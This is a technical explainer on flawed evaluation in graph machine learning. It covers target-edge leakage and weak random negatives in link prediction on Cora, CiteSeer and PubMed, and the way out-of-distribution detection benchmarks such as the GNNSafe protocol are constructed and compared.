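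## What goes wrong when the same graphs are used to predict links?

Link prediction means estimating whether two nodes have, or will have, an edge between them. Researchers test it on the same citation and co-purchase graphs by hiding some edges and checking whether a model can distinguish them from unlinked pairs. Sometimes the hidden edges stay in the graph the model uses. Studies also use different splits and metrics. The unlinked pairs are usually so unrelated that simple methods can reject them. With harder pairs, typical scores on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed fall by about half or more, and the ranking of methods changes.

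### Turning a citation graph into a test

A common split of Cora uses 85% of the edges for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. The test set then contains about 528 hidden citations, called positives, and the same number of negatives, which are random pairs of papers with no citation between them.

A standard model for this task is the graph autoencoder (GAE), also from Kipf and Welling. A GCN computes a vector $z_i$ for each node, and the score of a pair is the dot product $z_i^\top z_j$. Three metrics are common:

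- **AUROC** is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative.
- **Hits@K** is the share of positives with fewer than $K$ negatives above them.
- **Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** is the average of $1/\text{rank}$, where a positive has rank 1 if it beats every negative.

The same predictions can look mediocre or almost perfect depending on the metric. For example, if three positives rank 1st, 2nd and 10th against 500 negatives, the MRR is 53%, Hits@3 is 67% and AUROC is 99.3%.

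### When the answer stays in the graph

In link prediction, a model can pass information along the same edge it has to predict. Suppose three papers form a chain A–B–C, and the model must score the real citation B–C and the unlinked pair A–C. Each paper's only feature is a unique marker, and the model applies one GCN step with the identity matrix as its weights.

| Graph used for propagation | Score of B–C (real) | Score of A–C (unlinked) |
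|---|---|---|
| B–C left in | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| B–C removed | 0 | 0 |

When the edge is in the graph, B and C receive each other's markers, so their vectors overlap. Removing it leaves C with no neighbours, and the model cannot distinguish the real citation from the false one.

If the edge being predicted stays in the graph during testing, the model's input contains the answer. When such edges are present only during training, the model learns to recognise pairs that have already exchanged information, a clue that test pairs lack.

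Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, found that common software made it easy to leave the target edges, the ones the model is learning to predict, in the training graph by mistake. PyTorch Geometric did not support removing the target edges when it built training batches. The official examples for another library, DGL, did not remove them for the library's first four years.

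The effect should be largest for nodes with few neighbours, because one edge makes up much of their neighbourhood. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GraphSAGE on ogbl-citation2, a graph of 2.9 million papers. They always removed the test edges and varied only which target edges stayed in the graph during training. The table gives MRR in percent.

| Neighbours of the less connected paper | Targets left in | All targets removed | SpotTarget |
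|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 48.6 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Fewer than 5 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Fewer than 10 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| All test links | 82.1 | 81.5 | 82.2 |

Removing every target helps poorly connected papers but slightly lowers the overall score. The targets in a training batch are also part of each other's neighbourhoods, so removing them all damages the graph. Zhu and colleagues' method, SpotTarget, removes a training target only if at least one end has few neighbours. The overall MRR hardly differs between the three procedures, which hides a gain of 24 points for the least connected papers. On a very sparse graph of shopping queries and products, SpotTarget raised GraphSAGE's MRR from 4.4% to 65.9%.

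Leaving the test edges in the graph inflates scores and can change how models rank. On ogbl-collab, a graph of scientific collaborations, GraphSAGE had a Hits@50 of 57.6% without the test edges and 83.8% with them. SEAL, which uses the part of the graph around each pair of nodes, rose from 55.2% to 99.9%.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the small citation graphs, but most papers in Cora and CiteSeer have as few links as the nodes for which leaving the target links in the graph during training did the most harm. The harm should be smaller in the Amazon graphs, which are much denser.

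### Incompatible splits and metrics

In *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023) found no standard evaluation procedure for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Some papers use one fixed 85/5/10 split, which leaves about 4,500 training edges on Cora, while others use ten random 70/10/20 splits, which leave about 3,700 each. Some papers also put the validation edges back into the graph for testing.

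That last choice can greatly change a model's score and rank. On ogbl-collab, the original paper on the Neo-GNN model left out the validation edges, although the other methods used them, and reported a Hits@50 of 57.5%. Li and colleagues included them and got 66.1%, which moved Neo-GNN from what would have been seventh place in their comparison to first.

They also tuned 14 trainable methods over shared ranges of settings, with a few exceptions, and ran five simple heuristics. Tuning raised the GAE's AUROC from the originally published 91.0% to 95.1% on Cora and from 89.5% to 97.1% on CiteSeer. It came second on CiteSeer by MRR, less than a point behind the best model.

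Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, also changed the architecture by adding residual connections, removing the nonlinear functions between GCN layers and widening the network. GAE's Hits@100 on Cora rose from 66.8% to 88.2%, close to the 89.1% published for NCN, a newer model that uses the common neighbours of each pair. When they gave NCN similar improvements, it led the new GAE by 0.9 points on Cora, 1.7 on CiteSeer and 1.2 on PubMed. NCN's design may still help, but by far less than the original 22-point gap on Cora.

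Li and colleagues' more ordinary GAE has a higher Hits@100 of 92.8% on Cora, but the two results come from different splits. Li and colleagues consider this metric uninformative on the smaller graphs. With about 528 negatives, a hidden citation counts as a success even if 99 negatives score higher.

AUROC separates the leading methods poorly. On PubMed, all 11 GNN-based methods had an AUROC between 97.0% and 99.1%, while their MRR ranged from 16.7% to 44.7%. Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla (2015), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods*, had already called AUROC deceptive for this task. They expected predictions further into the future to be worse, but AUROC only fluctuated.

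*Link Prediction without Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Silva and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a graph with 10,000 nodes, 100,000 edges and 99.9 million unlinked pairs. If a model ranks one million unlinked pairs above every real link, its top million suggestions are all wrong, but its AUROC is still 0.99 because those million are only 1% of the unlinked pairs.

### Choosing settings on the test links

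Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms*, measured what happens when researchers skip the validation set and tune on the test links. They compared 11 methods on 60 networks using

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{|\text{AUC}^* - \text{AUC}'|}{\text{AUC}^*}$$

where $\text{AUC}^*$ is the AUROC with settings chosen on the test links and $\text{AUC}'$ is the AUROC on the same links with settings chosen on validation links. The average was 3.6%. It ranged from 0.5% for a simple path-counting method to 5.7% for the GNN and 7.7% for a method that spreads similarity scores through the network. When 10% to 25% of the links were in the test set, DeepWalk came first with tuning on the test links, but the GNN beat it with proper validation.

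The 3.6% probably overstates the effect of tuning alone, because proper validation also left fewer links for training. Jiao and colleagues attribute the deep learning methods' larger losses partly to this. Many of the networks have only a few hundred edges, and none is Cora, CiteSeer or PubMed. The result still shows that this kind of leakage, also found in node classification, favours methods with more to tune.

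Tao Zhou, one of the study's authors, once defended tuning on test links in an argument with his co-author Junming Huang. Huang withdrew his name from their 2014 paper, and Zhou now writes that Huang was right.

### Why random negatives are easy

Papers linked by a citation in Cora often have a neighbour in common, while two random papers seldom do. When Li and colleagues ranked pairs by their number of common neighbours alone, 43% of the hidden Cora citations ranked above all but at most nine of the negative (unlinked) pairs.

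Random sampling also lets a method distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones partly by degree, the number of neighbours a node has. A node with ten edges is ten times as likely as a node with one to appear at a given end of a randomly chosen edge, but the two are equally likely to appear in a random pair. In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored each pair by multiplying the two nodes' degrees, $k_i k_j$. This crude method averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on 90 graphs without node features and ranked 13th of 26 methods.

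Their formula for the AUROC shows how this can happen. If the logarithm of the degree is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the degrees of linked nodes are otherwise unrelated, the formula simplifies to $\Phi(\sigma)$, which is 0.84 for $\sigma = 1$. When they drew negatives with the same bias toward high-degree nodes as the linked pairs, the degree method's AUROC fell to 0.54 and it ranked last, while the GCN rose from 14th to second. The new ranking also agreed better with how well the methods recommended links for individual nodes.

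Another weakness is that every hidden link is ranked against the same unlinked pairs. If one of those pairs scores higher than every hidden link, no hidden link can rank first, and the MRR cannot exceed 50%. Something like this may have happened to the GAE on PubMed, which ranked only 2% of hidden links first but 32% in the top three. It would also help explain why MRR varied so much between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 5.2 points on Cora.

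### How HeaRT chooses harder negatives

Li and colleagues' alternative, the Heuristic Related Sampling Technique (HeaRT), gives each hidden edge its own negatives. For a citation between papers $a$ and $b$, it selects 250 false partners for $a$ and 250 for $b$. On the citation networks, three heuristics rank the possible partners:

- resource allocation, which counts common neighbours but gives less weight to those with many links
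- personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to the paper reaches the candidate
- the similarity of the two papers' word features

Each candidate keeps its best rank from the three lists, so a paper ranked third for common neighbours and 900th for word similarity counts as third. HeaRT takes the 250 highest-ranked candidates as negatives and adds random ones if there are too few. It uses these negatives only for validation and testing, and training still uses random negatives.

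This table shows each method's MRR in percent, with its rank in brackets. There were 19 methods, but NBFNet took too long to test on PubMed with HeaRT. It had ranked first on PubMed with random negatives.

| Method | Cora, random | Cora, HeaRT | CiteSeer, random | CiteSeer, HeaRT | PubMed, random | PubMed, HeaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 30.0 (10) | 18.3 (1) | 63.3 (2) | 25.3 (2) | 16.7 (14) | 5.3 (9) |
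| GCN | 32.5 (5) | 16.6 (2) | 50.0 (7) | 21.1 (7) | 19.9 (11) | 7.1 (5) |
| GraphSAGE | 37.8 (1) | 14.7 (5) | 47.8 (9) | 21.1 (7) | 22.7 (8) | 9.4 (1) |
| NCN | 32.9 (4) | 14.7 (6) | 55.0 (5) | 28.7 (1) | 35.7 (3) | 5.8 (8) |
| SEAL | 26.7 (13) | 10.7 (16) | 39.4 (12) | 13.2 (13) | 38.1 (2) | 5.9 (7) |
| MLP | 31.2 (8) | 13.5 (12) | 43.5 (11) | 22.6 (5) | 16.5 (16) | 6.4 (6) |
| Resource allocation | 30.8 (9) | 11.8 (14) | 27.6 (18) | 10.8 (15) | 15.6 (17) | 2.5 (16) |

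Simple GNNs rank highest on Cora and PubMed under HeaRT, while the more elaborate SEAL loses its high rank on PubMed. Some of the changes in rank on Cora may be due to noise in the old scores. For example, GraphSAGE's old score of 37.8% had a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

HeaRT reduced the average standard deviation of MRR on Cora by 85%, to 0.8 points. Scores also fell, so the standard deviation dropped less as a share of the average MRR, from 18% to 6%. The runs differed only in their random seed, and all of them hid the same citations.

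Li and colleagues released the splits and negatives in a supplementary dataset (2023), so later papers can run the same test. *TGSBM* (2026) uses HeaRT and reports that the MRR of LPFormer, a graph transformer, drops from 65.4% to 9.9% on PubMed. It also ranks its own model first on Cora with 17.0% and on CiteSeer with 26.9%. But in 2023, Li and colleagues reported 18.3% for the GAE on Cora and 28.7% for NCN on CiteSeer. Unless the setups differ, the *TGSBM* model ranks first only because the paper lists lower baseline scores than those reported in 2023.

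### Are hard negatives fair?

HeaRT may be biased against the heuristics that select its negatives. If the negatives are the false partners that resource allocation scores highest, it will have difficulty ranking the real partner above them. Its fall from ninth to 14th on Cora fits this explanation, but it did poorly on CiteSeer and PubMed even with random negatives. The MLP also relies on word features, yet it rose on those two graphs. On ogbl-collab, resource allocation came third under HeaRT, so any bias did not keep it from ranking high there. Li and colleagues did not test HeaRT with each heuristic left out in turn, which would show how much each one affects the ranking.

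Hard negatives can also introduce a new shortcut, as Li and colleagues found on ogbl-collab. About 46% of its test links join authors who had already worked together in the training years. In one version of the test, the researchers excluded known collaborators from the negatives, so a past collaboration almost always indicated a positive. Scoring pairs by the shortest path between the two authors gave an MRR of 46.7%, second among all methods. When past collaborators could serve as negatives, this method's MRR fell to 2.7%.

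Some hard negatives may not be true negatives. A highly similar pair could be two papers whose citation link is missing from the data or, in Cora and CiteSeer, two copies of the same paper. Choosing negatives by feature similarity would tend to select such copies, and the test would then penalise a model for scoring them as closely related.

HeaRT is also a harder test on larger graphs. Its 250 false partners are the top 9% of candidates in Cora but the top 1.3% in PubMed, so PubMed's lower scores do not prove that its citations are harder to predict.

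For small graphs, experimenters could avoid choosing negatives by ranking each real partner against every unlinked paper. Li and colleagues rejected this as requiring too much computation in general, but on Cora it would take only about 11 times as many comparisons as HeaRT. A GAE could do this easily because it computes each paper's vector once, but SEAL would be much slower because it has to process a separate subgraph for every pair. Huang, Silva and colleagues use a larger set of negatives, ranking the hidden edges against all unlinked pairs in the graph, of which Cora has about 3.7 million.

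## How are these graphs turned into tests of out-of-distribution detectors?

Researchers alter some nodes of a graph, or withhold some classes during training, and then check whether a detector can pick out the altered or withheld nodes. Nodes like the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and nodes the detector should flag are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Much of the later work on Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS follows the protocol that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced alongside a detector called GNNSafe in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*.

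### Why flag a node at all?

A node classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on. The softmax divides a total probability of one among them, so a paper on an entirely new topic still gets an old label, sometimes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that screens transactions for fraud. When fraudsters change their methods, the model receives transactions unlike those it was trained on, and a detector could send them for extra checks before the system approves or rejects them.

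What a detector should flag depends on its purpose. Suppose a model trained on older papers receives a new paper about neural networks, written in today's vocabulary. Someone looking for new topics would want the detector to accept the paper, but someone checking whether the model is outdated would want it flagged. *What Information Matters?* (2026) covers both purposes because its definition of OOD includes changes in the features and edges as well as changes in how the labels depend on them.

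### Three metrics on eight nodes

A detector gives each node a score, with higher scores for less familiar nodes. Suppose it ranks four ID and four OOD nodes like this:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD |

AUROC works as it does in link prediction, with OOD nodes as the positives. The OOD node scores higher than the ID node in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 81%.

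FPR95 measures errors at one threshold, which researchers set in one of two ways. Wu and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID nodes, and report the share of OOD nodes it also accepts. With four ID nodes, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must lie just above 7. Three of the four OOD nodes then pass, and FPR95 is 75%. Other researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD nodes, and report the share of ID nodes it wrongly flags. To catch all four OOD nodes, it must flag every node that scores 4 or more, including one ID node, so FPR95 is 25%.

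AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, also depends on which group counts as positive. If OOD is positive, we go down the list from the highest score and, at each OOD node, record the share of nodes so far that are OOD. These shares are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 80%. If ID is positive, we start from the lowest score and get 1, 1, 1 and 4/7, which average 89%. AUPR also changes with the relative sizes of the groups. A detector that cannot tell the two groups apart has an AUROC of about 50% whatever their sizes, but its AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test.

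These differences can cause problems within a single table. *G-OSR* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2025) defines FPR95 as the share of familiar nodes flagged by mistake. Yet all 12 of its scores for the GKDE detector on Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS match those of Wu and colleagues, who use the opposite definition. In the paper's Cora results, two other detectors, ODIN and AnomalyDAE, have AUROCs slightly below chance (46.7% and 48.2%), but their AUPRs are 21.1% and 65.3%. The most likely explanation is that AUPR was calculated with ID as the positive class for one detector and OOD for the other.

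### From class outputs to an energy score

GNNSafe needs no separate detection network. It computes an "energy" from the logits, which are the numbers that a classifier produces for each class before the softmax. Let $h_c$ be a node's logit for class $c$. The softmax gives

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{h_y}}{\sum_c e^{h_c}}$$

In an energy-based model, each outcome has an energy, and lower energy means higher probability:

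$$p(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{e^{-E}}$$

The two expressions agree if $E(y) = -h_y$ and the denominators are equal. Taking logarithms of the denominators gives the energy of the node as a whole:

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{h_c}$$

A node with at least one large logit has low energy, which the detector reads as a sign of familiarity. The usual alternative is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which treats a node as familiar if its top class has a high probability. The two can disagree:

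| Logits for three classes | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | −5.02 |
| 0, −4, −5 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | −1.68 |

The first two rows differ by 5 in every logit. The softmax cancels this shift, so the two nodes look equally familiar under MSP. Under energy, however, the second node looks even less familiar than the node in the third row, which has no clear predicted class.

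Why should ID nodes have low energy? Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes it down. In a training step, the logit of the correct class $y$ rises in proportion to $1-p(y)$, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. If the logits could move freely, a small step would therefore change the energy in proportion to

$$-\Big(p(y)\,(1-p(y)) - \sum_{c \ne y} p(c)^2\Big)$$

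This is negative whenever the correct class already has more than half the probability, so the energy of a node that the model classifies confidently and correctly does fall. But we can infer little from this argument about the gap between ID and OOD nodes. All nodes share the same weights, so a step that lowers the energy of training papers may also lower that of unfamiliar ones. The classification loss also stays the same when all of a node's logits shift equally, so the loss alone does not fix the energy at any particular level.

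### One step of score propagation

GNNSafe then averages the energies along the edges. This is score propagation, and it resembles label propagation except that it spreads the detector's scores instead of known labels:

$$E_i^{(k)} = \alpha E_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} E_j^{(k-1)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the node's own score. Wu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and two steps. The procedure has no trainable parameters and runs after the classifier has been trained.

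In a small example graph, nodes A, B and C are ID and nodes D and E are OOD. The edges are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E.

| Node | Group | Energy before | Average of neighbours | Energy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | −6 | −3.50 | −4.75 |
| B | ID | −5 | −4.00 | −4.50 |
| C | ID | −2 | −4.67 | −3.33 |
| D | OOD | −3 | −1.50 | −2.25 |
| E | OOD | −1 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

Before the step, C looks less familiar than D, even though C is ID and D is OOD. The step lowers C's energy because C's neighbours are mostly familiar, and E raises D's energy. Both OOD nodes then score above all three ID nodes, and AUROC rises from 83% to 100%.

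But the result depends on the edges. If E were linked to A instead of D, its energy would drop from −1 to −3.5, below C's −3.33. Propagation would still correct the order of C and D, but it would misrank E, which the detector had ranked correctly. The procedure therefore relies on OOD nodes linking mostly to one another. More propagation steps also make the scores in a connected region more alike. In a test on Cora, Wu and colleagues found that AUROC rose and then fell as they increased the number of steps to 64.

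### The GNNSafe protocol

For Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, Wu and colleagues create OOD nodes in three ways.

| Construction | What differs in OOD nodes | What they share with ID nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Structure manipulation | edges | features |
| Feature interpolation | features | edges |
| Label leave-out | class, with its usual words and links | the same graph |

Structure manipulation keeps the papers but replaces their citations with edges from a stochastic block model. This model divides nodes into blocks and randomly links each pair with a probability that depends only on their blocks. Wu and colleagues do not give the probabilities. In a later version of the construction, described below, the blocks are the classes, and the probability is the original graph's density multiplied by one factor for pairs within a class and another for pairs in different classes. If these factors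 were 1.5 and 0.5, about 40% of the new edges in Cora would join papers of the same class, compared with about 80% of the real citations. Cora's heavily cited papers would also no longer have many more links than other papers, because every paper in a class has the same expected number of links.

Feature interpolation keeps the edges and mixes the features of randomly chosen nodes. Mixing a paper that has only the word "neuron", (1, 0), with one that has only "gene", (0, 1), might give (0.3, 0.7). No real paper in Cora has such features, since each word is marked as either present (1) or absent (0).

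In both constructions, the model trains on the original graph, and the altered copy is used only for testing. The copy is a separate graph, so score propagation never mixes altered and unaltered nodes. Every node in the copy seems to count as OOD. On Cora with altered edges, ODIN has a near-chance AUROC of 49.9% and an AUPR of 27.0%, which matches the share of positives if the test set contains 1,000 ID papers and all 2,708 altered ones. The OOD nodes would then include copies of the 140 labelled training papers, and under structure manipulation these copies have the same words that the model trained on.

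Label leave-out uses real nodes that stay in the original graph, where they may link to ID nodes. Wu and colleagues describe these nodes as unseen in training, but do not specify whether training leaves out only their labels or removes the nodes altogether. The difference matters because, if the withheld papers remain in the graph during training, a GCN still uses their word features to compute the representations of labelled neighbours.

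Wu and colleagues use the Planetoid split for the ID nodes on Cora. On the other two graphs, they split the ID nodes at random, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They train a two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units for 200 passes and test the version with the lowest classification loss on the validation nodes. Basic GNNSafe therefore uses no OOD examples for training or for choosing settings.

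### Which classes do they hold out?

The paper does not name the withheld classes, but its results for Cora allow a good guess. Every published accuracy on the ID classes is a whole number of 316ths (88.92% is 281/316), which suggests 316 ID test papers. ODIN's AUPR of 24.27% then implies 986 OOD papers. In Zou and colleagues' count of class sizes, the only set of classes that adds up to 986 is theory (351), reinforcement learning (217) and genetic algorithms (418).

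The remaining four classes should contribute about 636 of the 1,000 test papers, but the accuracies imply only 316. Excluding the largest class, neural networks, lowers the expected number to 334, which is close to 316. So the ID classes are probably probabilistic methods, case-based reasoning and rule learning, with neural networks in neither the ID nor the OOD group.

Those papers may have served as examples for outlier exposure, which means training a detector with examples labelled as OOD. Wu and colleagues call the version of their detector that does this GNNSafe++. It adds a second term to the loss:

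$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \max(0,\, E_i - t_{\text{in}})^2 + \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O} \max(0,\, t_{\text{out}} - E_j)^2$$

$I$ is the set of labelled ID nodes and $O$ the set of exposure examples. The first sum penalises ID nodes with energies above $t_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises exposure examples with energies below $t_{\text{out}}$. With thresholds of −7 and −2, for example, an ID node at −5 and an exposure example at −4 would each add a squared error of 4 before averaging.

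Wu and colleagues do not explain where the exposure examples for the altered graphs come from. If the same random procedure produced both the exposure examples and the test nodes, GNNSafe++ would have been trained on the same kind of change it is tested on, whereas someone who deploys a detector rarely knows in advance what the unfamiliar data will look like.

Later papers kept the basic design. *GOLD* (2025) builds on the released code but generates artificial outliers instead of using real exposure examples. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) extends the three constructions to CiteSeer and PubMed, and *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (September 2026) still used these constructions on the original three graphs. According to *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure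 with Large Language Models* (2025), most work on individual nodes treats randomly chosen classes as OOD because there is no established benchmark of real shifts.

### Changes of time and place

Wu and colleagues also test on two datasets that already contain a distribution shift. On ogbn-arxiv, papers from before 2015 are ID, papers from 2015 and 2016 serve as exposure examples, and papers from 2018 to 2020 are OOD. This split simulates a classifier that stays in use as research moves on. Most topics continue across these periods, so many OOD papers belong to classes the model was trained on.

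The second dataset contains one social network per region from the streaming site Twitch. The task is to predict whether a user streams mature content. The model trains on the German network and uses the British one for exposure. Users in the Spanish, French and Russian networks count as OOD. A company would face a similar shift when deploying a model in a new country. As with the altered copies of Cora, the OOD nodes have no links to the ID nodes.

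### Popularity, locality and density

Most datasets have no dates or regions. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, devised shifts that need only the graph. They rank all nodes by a structural property, make one half in-distribution (ID) and the other half out-of-distribution (OOD), and leave every feature, edge and label unchanged. The ID half is split into training (30% of all nodes), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. In the OOD half, the nodes that differ most from the training nodes (40% of all nodes) form the test set, and the remaining 10% are a buffer between that set and the ID half.

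PageRank measures a node's popularity as the share of time a random walker spends there if it follows edges but sometimes jumps to a random node. The more popular half of the nodes is ID. This split imitates a project that labels the most visited web pages or the most cited papers first and then applies the model to obscure ones. It also resembles a split by date, because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

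The locality split uses personalised PageRank, one of the heuristics in HeaRT. Nodes near a chosen starting node have high PageRank scores and are ID, and distant nodes are OOD. Data would have this bias if it were collected by a web crawler that follows links, or by moving from one social media user to that user's friends.

Density is the local clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that have a link between them:

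$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i - 1)}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the number of links between the neighbours and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours. In the five-node graph above, C has three neighbours, of which only A and B are linked, so its coefficient is 1/3. The coefficient is 1 for A and B and 0 for D. Nodes with high values are ID. This shift has the weakest connection to a practical situation. Bazhenov and colleagues chose it mainly because the coefficient depends on triangles, which standard GNNs cannot count.

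A structural difference does not always make a node hard to classify. Under the locality shift, a simple GNN lost 30.9 points of accuracy on the OOD nodes of Amazon Photo but only 1.2 on those of Coauthor CS. Bazhenov and colleagues also found that, under the popularity shift, a network with a modified architecture classified OOD nodes better on five of seven datasets and tied on the other two, but was worse at flagging them on all seven. If a model classifies unpopular papers well, it is debatable whether a detector should flag them.

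### Changes to the text

The constructions so far treat features as numbers. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, introduced TextTopoOOD, a set of tests on 11 networks whose nodes have readable text. Besides mixing features and rewiring edges, it includes changes to the wording itself:

| Change | Situation it stands for |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms or antonyms and add typing errors | new marketing terms, careless writing |
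| Rewire edges with a block model | papers on old topics that cite new kinds of work |
| Swap texts between nodes | a hijacked account, or a product with the wrong description |
| Withhold classes that are similar or dissimilar to the rest | a new topic close to known ones, or far from them |
| Test on later years | an archive that keeps growing |

Another test reconnects the nodes by text similarity, so that links follow content either much more or much less closely than before. Wang, Qiu and colleagues choose which classes to withhold by giving the class names and descriptions to a language model, Claude. Withholding machine learning theory from a model trained on machine learning should be a harder test than withholding music, because machine learning theory shares terminology and citations with machine learning. GNNSafe's version of label leave-out has no such control over difficulty.

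Cai and colleagues go further by generating the whole graph, which lets them change one property at a time. In one test, they swap edges without changing how many edges each node has or how many connect each pair of classes. A detector therefore can't succeed by detecting a drop in homophily, as it might on a rewired copy of Cora. They also pick the OOD nodes at random from across the graph, so in-distribution and OOD nodes are neighbours. These graphs can show which kinds of change a detector responds to, but they don't represent any particular application.

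### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition is the task closest to label leave-out. The model must assign nodes from known classes to the right class and reject nodes from any other class. This setup represents a system that stays in use as new research fields or product categories appear.

G-OSR applies this task to the standard graphs with fixed numbers of known and unknown classes:

| Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes |
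|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4 | 3 |
| CiteSeer | 4 | 2 |
| Amazon Photo | 6 | 2 |
| Coauthor CS | 8 | 7 |
| Coauthor Physics | 3 | 2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 20 | 20 |

In open-set recognition, only a node's class determines whether the model should reject it. If a paper about neural networks has its citations rewired, it is OOD under structure manipulation, but an open-set model trained on that class should still accept the paper and label it correctly. A detector that flags every unusual node could therefore do well on structure manipulation and badly on open-set recognition. Dong and colleagues nevertheless compare methods from both lines of research, and from anomaly detection, together. The anomaly detectors train without labels, so they can be scored only on rejection, and the results leave their classification accuracy blank.

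## How do the datasets' faults distort comparisons of out-of-distribution detectors?

The datasets' faults make progress look larger and more general than it is. On Cora, the detector GNNSafe wrongly accepted about 47% of out-of-distribution nodes on average at the usual threshold in 2023, and GOLD accepted 18% in 2025. Most of that improvement comes from two tests on artificially altered copies of the graph, which contain clues that have little to do with unfamiliar content. The improvement is much smaller on real papers from withheld classes, and smaller still on papers from later years.

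### Reported scores on Cora and Amazon Photo

Several later detectors build on GNNSafe, which computes an energy from the classifier's logits and averages it over neighbouring nodes. NODESAFE, the detector in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2024), adds two training penalties that push the logit vectors of different nodes towards similar lengths and sums. This limits extreme energies, which averaging would otherwise spread to neighbours. *GOLD* (2025) alternates between training a generator to imitate the hidden representations of in-distribution nodes and training the classifier to give these imitations higher energies.

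TIDE, the detector in *What Information Matters?* (2026), uses two helper networks during training, one given only the words and the other only the edges. A penalty discourages the main network from repeating what the helpers have learned. The paper also combines TIDE with DeGEM, a 2025 detector designed for graphs with little homophily.

These are the published results on Cora. Each cell gives FPR95, the share of OOD nodes the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID nodes, followed by AUROC in brackets. MSP, the classifier's highest softmax probability, is the simplest baseline.

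| Detector | Rewired edges | Mixed features | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.3 (70.9) | 64.9 (85.4) | 35.0 (91.4) |
| GNNSafe, 2023 | 73.2 (87.5) | 38.9 (93.4) | 30.8 (92.8) |
| NODESAFE, 2024 | 25.6 (94.1) | 23.1 (95.3) | 29.4 (93.8) |
| GOLD, 2025 | 21.9 (95.5) | 14.4 (96.6) | 17.3 (95.4) |
| TIDE, 2026 | 23.3 (95.2) | 8.1 (97.9) | 28.8 (93.7) |
| DeGEM with TIDE, 2026 | 15.0 (96.4) | 3.6 (99.1) | 20.6 (95.9) |

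TIDE's FPR95 is 50 points lower than GNNSafe's on rewired edges and 31 points lower on mixed features, but only two points lower on withheld classes. GOLD did much better on withheld classes, and its average FPR95 over the three tests (17.8%) is also lower than TIDE's (20.1%). On withheld classes, even MSP has an AUROC only 2.3 points below TIDE's.

On Amazon Photo, there was little left to improve after 2023:

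| Detector | Rewired edges | Mixed features | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.1 (98.3) | 8.7 (97.3) | 26.7 (94.0) |
| GNNSafe, 2023 | 0.0 (99.6) | 0.3 (98.6) | 6.6 (97.4) |
| NODESAFE, as rerun in 2026 | 0.0 (98.5) | 0.3 (98.4) | 10.8 (96.6) |
| GOLD, 2025 | 0.0 (100.0) | 0.1 (99.2) | 6.1 (97.3) |
| TIDE, 2026 | 0.0 (99.0) | 0.3 (98.7) | 8.1 (96.9) |

*What Information Matters?* compares TIDE, whose average FPR95 on Photo is 2.8%, with a new run of GNNSafe, which averaged 3.2%. TIDE therefore appears to improve on GNNSafe, although GNNSafe's published average is lower, at 2.3%.

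The ± values on the headline averages are also misleading. TIDE's average FPR95 on Cora appears as 20.09 ± 10.72, but 10.72 is the standard deviation across the three kinds of test. Across three random seeds on the same test, the standard deviation was only 0.4 to 1.3 points. GOLD's repeated runs on each test varied by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

### Clues in the altered graphs

Rewiring Cora changes which papers have links between them, but it also removes more than a third of the links. The edge counts in *What Information Matters?* show how much of each graph remains:

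| Graph | Classes | Edges before | Edges after | Share kept | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 10,556 | 6,696 | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 9,104 | 5,932 | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| PubMed | 3 | 88,648 | 74,188 | 83.7% | 83.3% |
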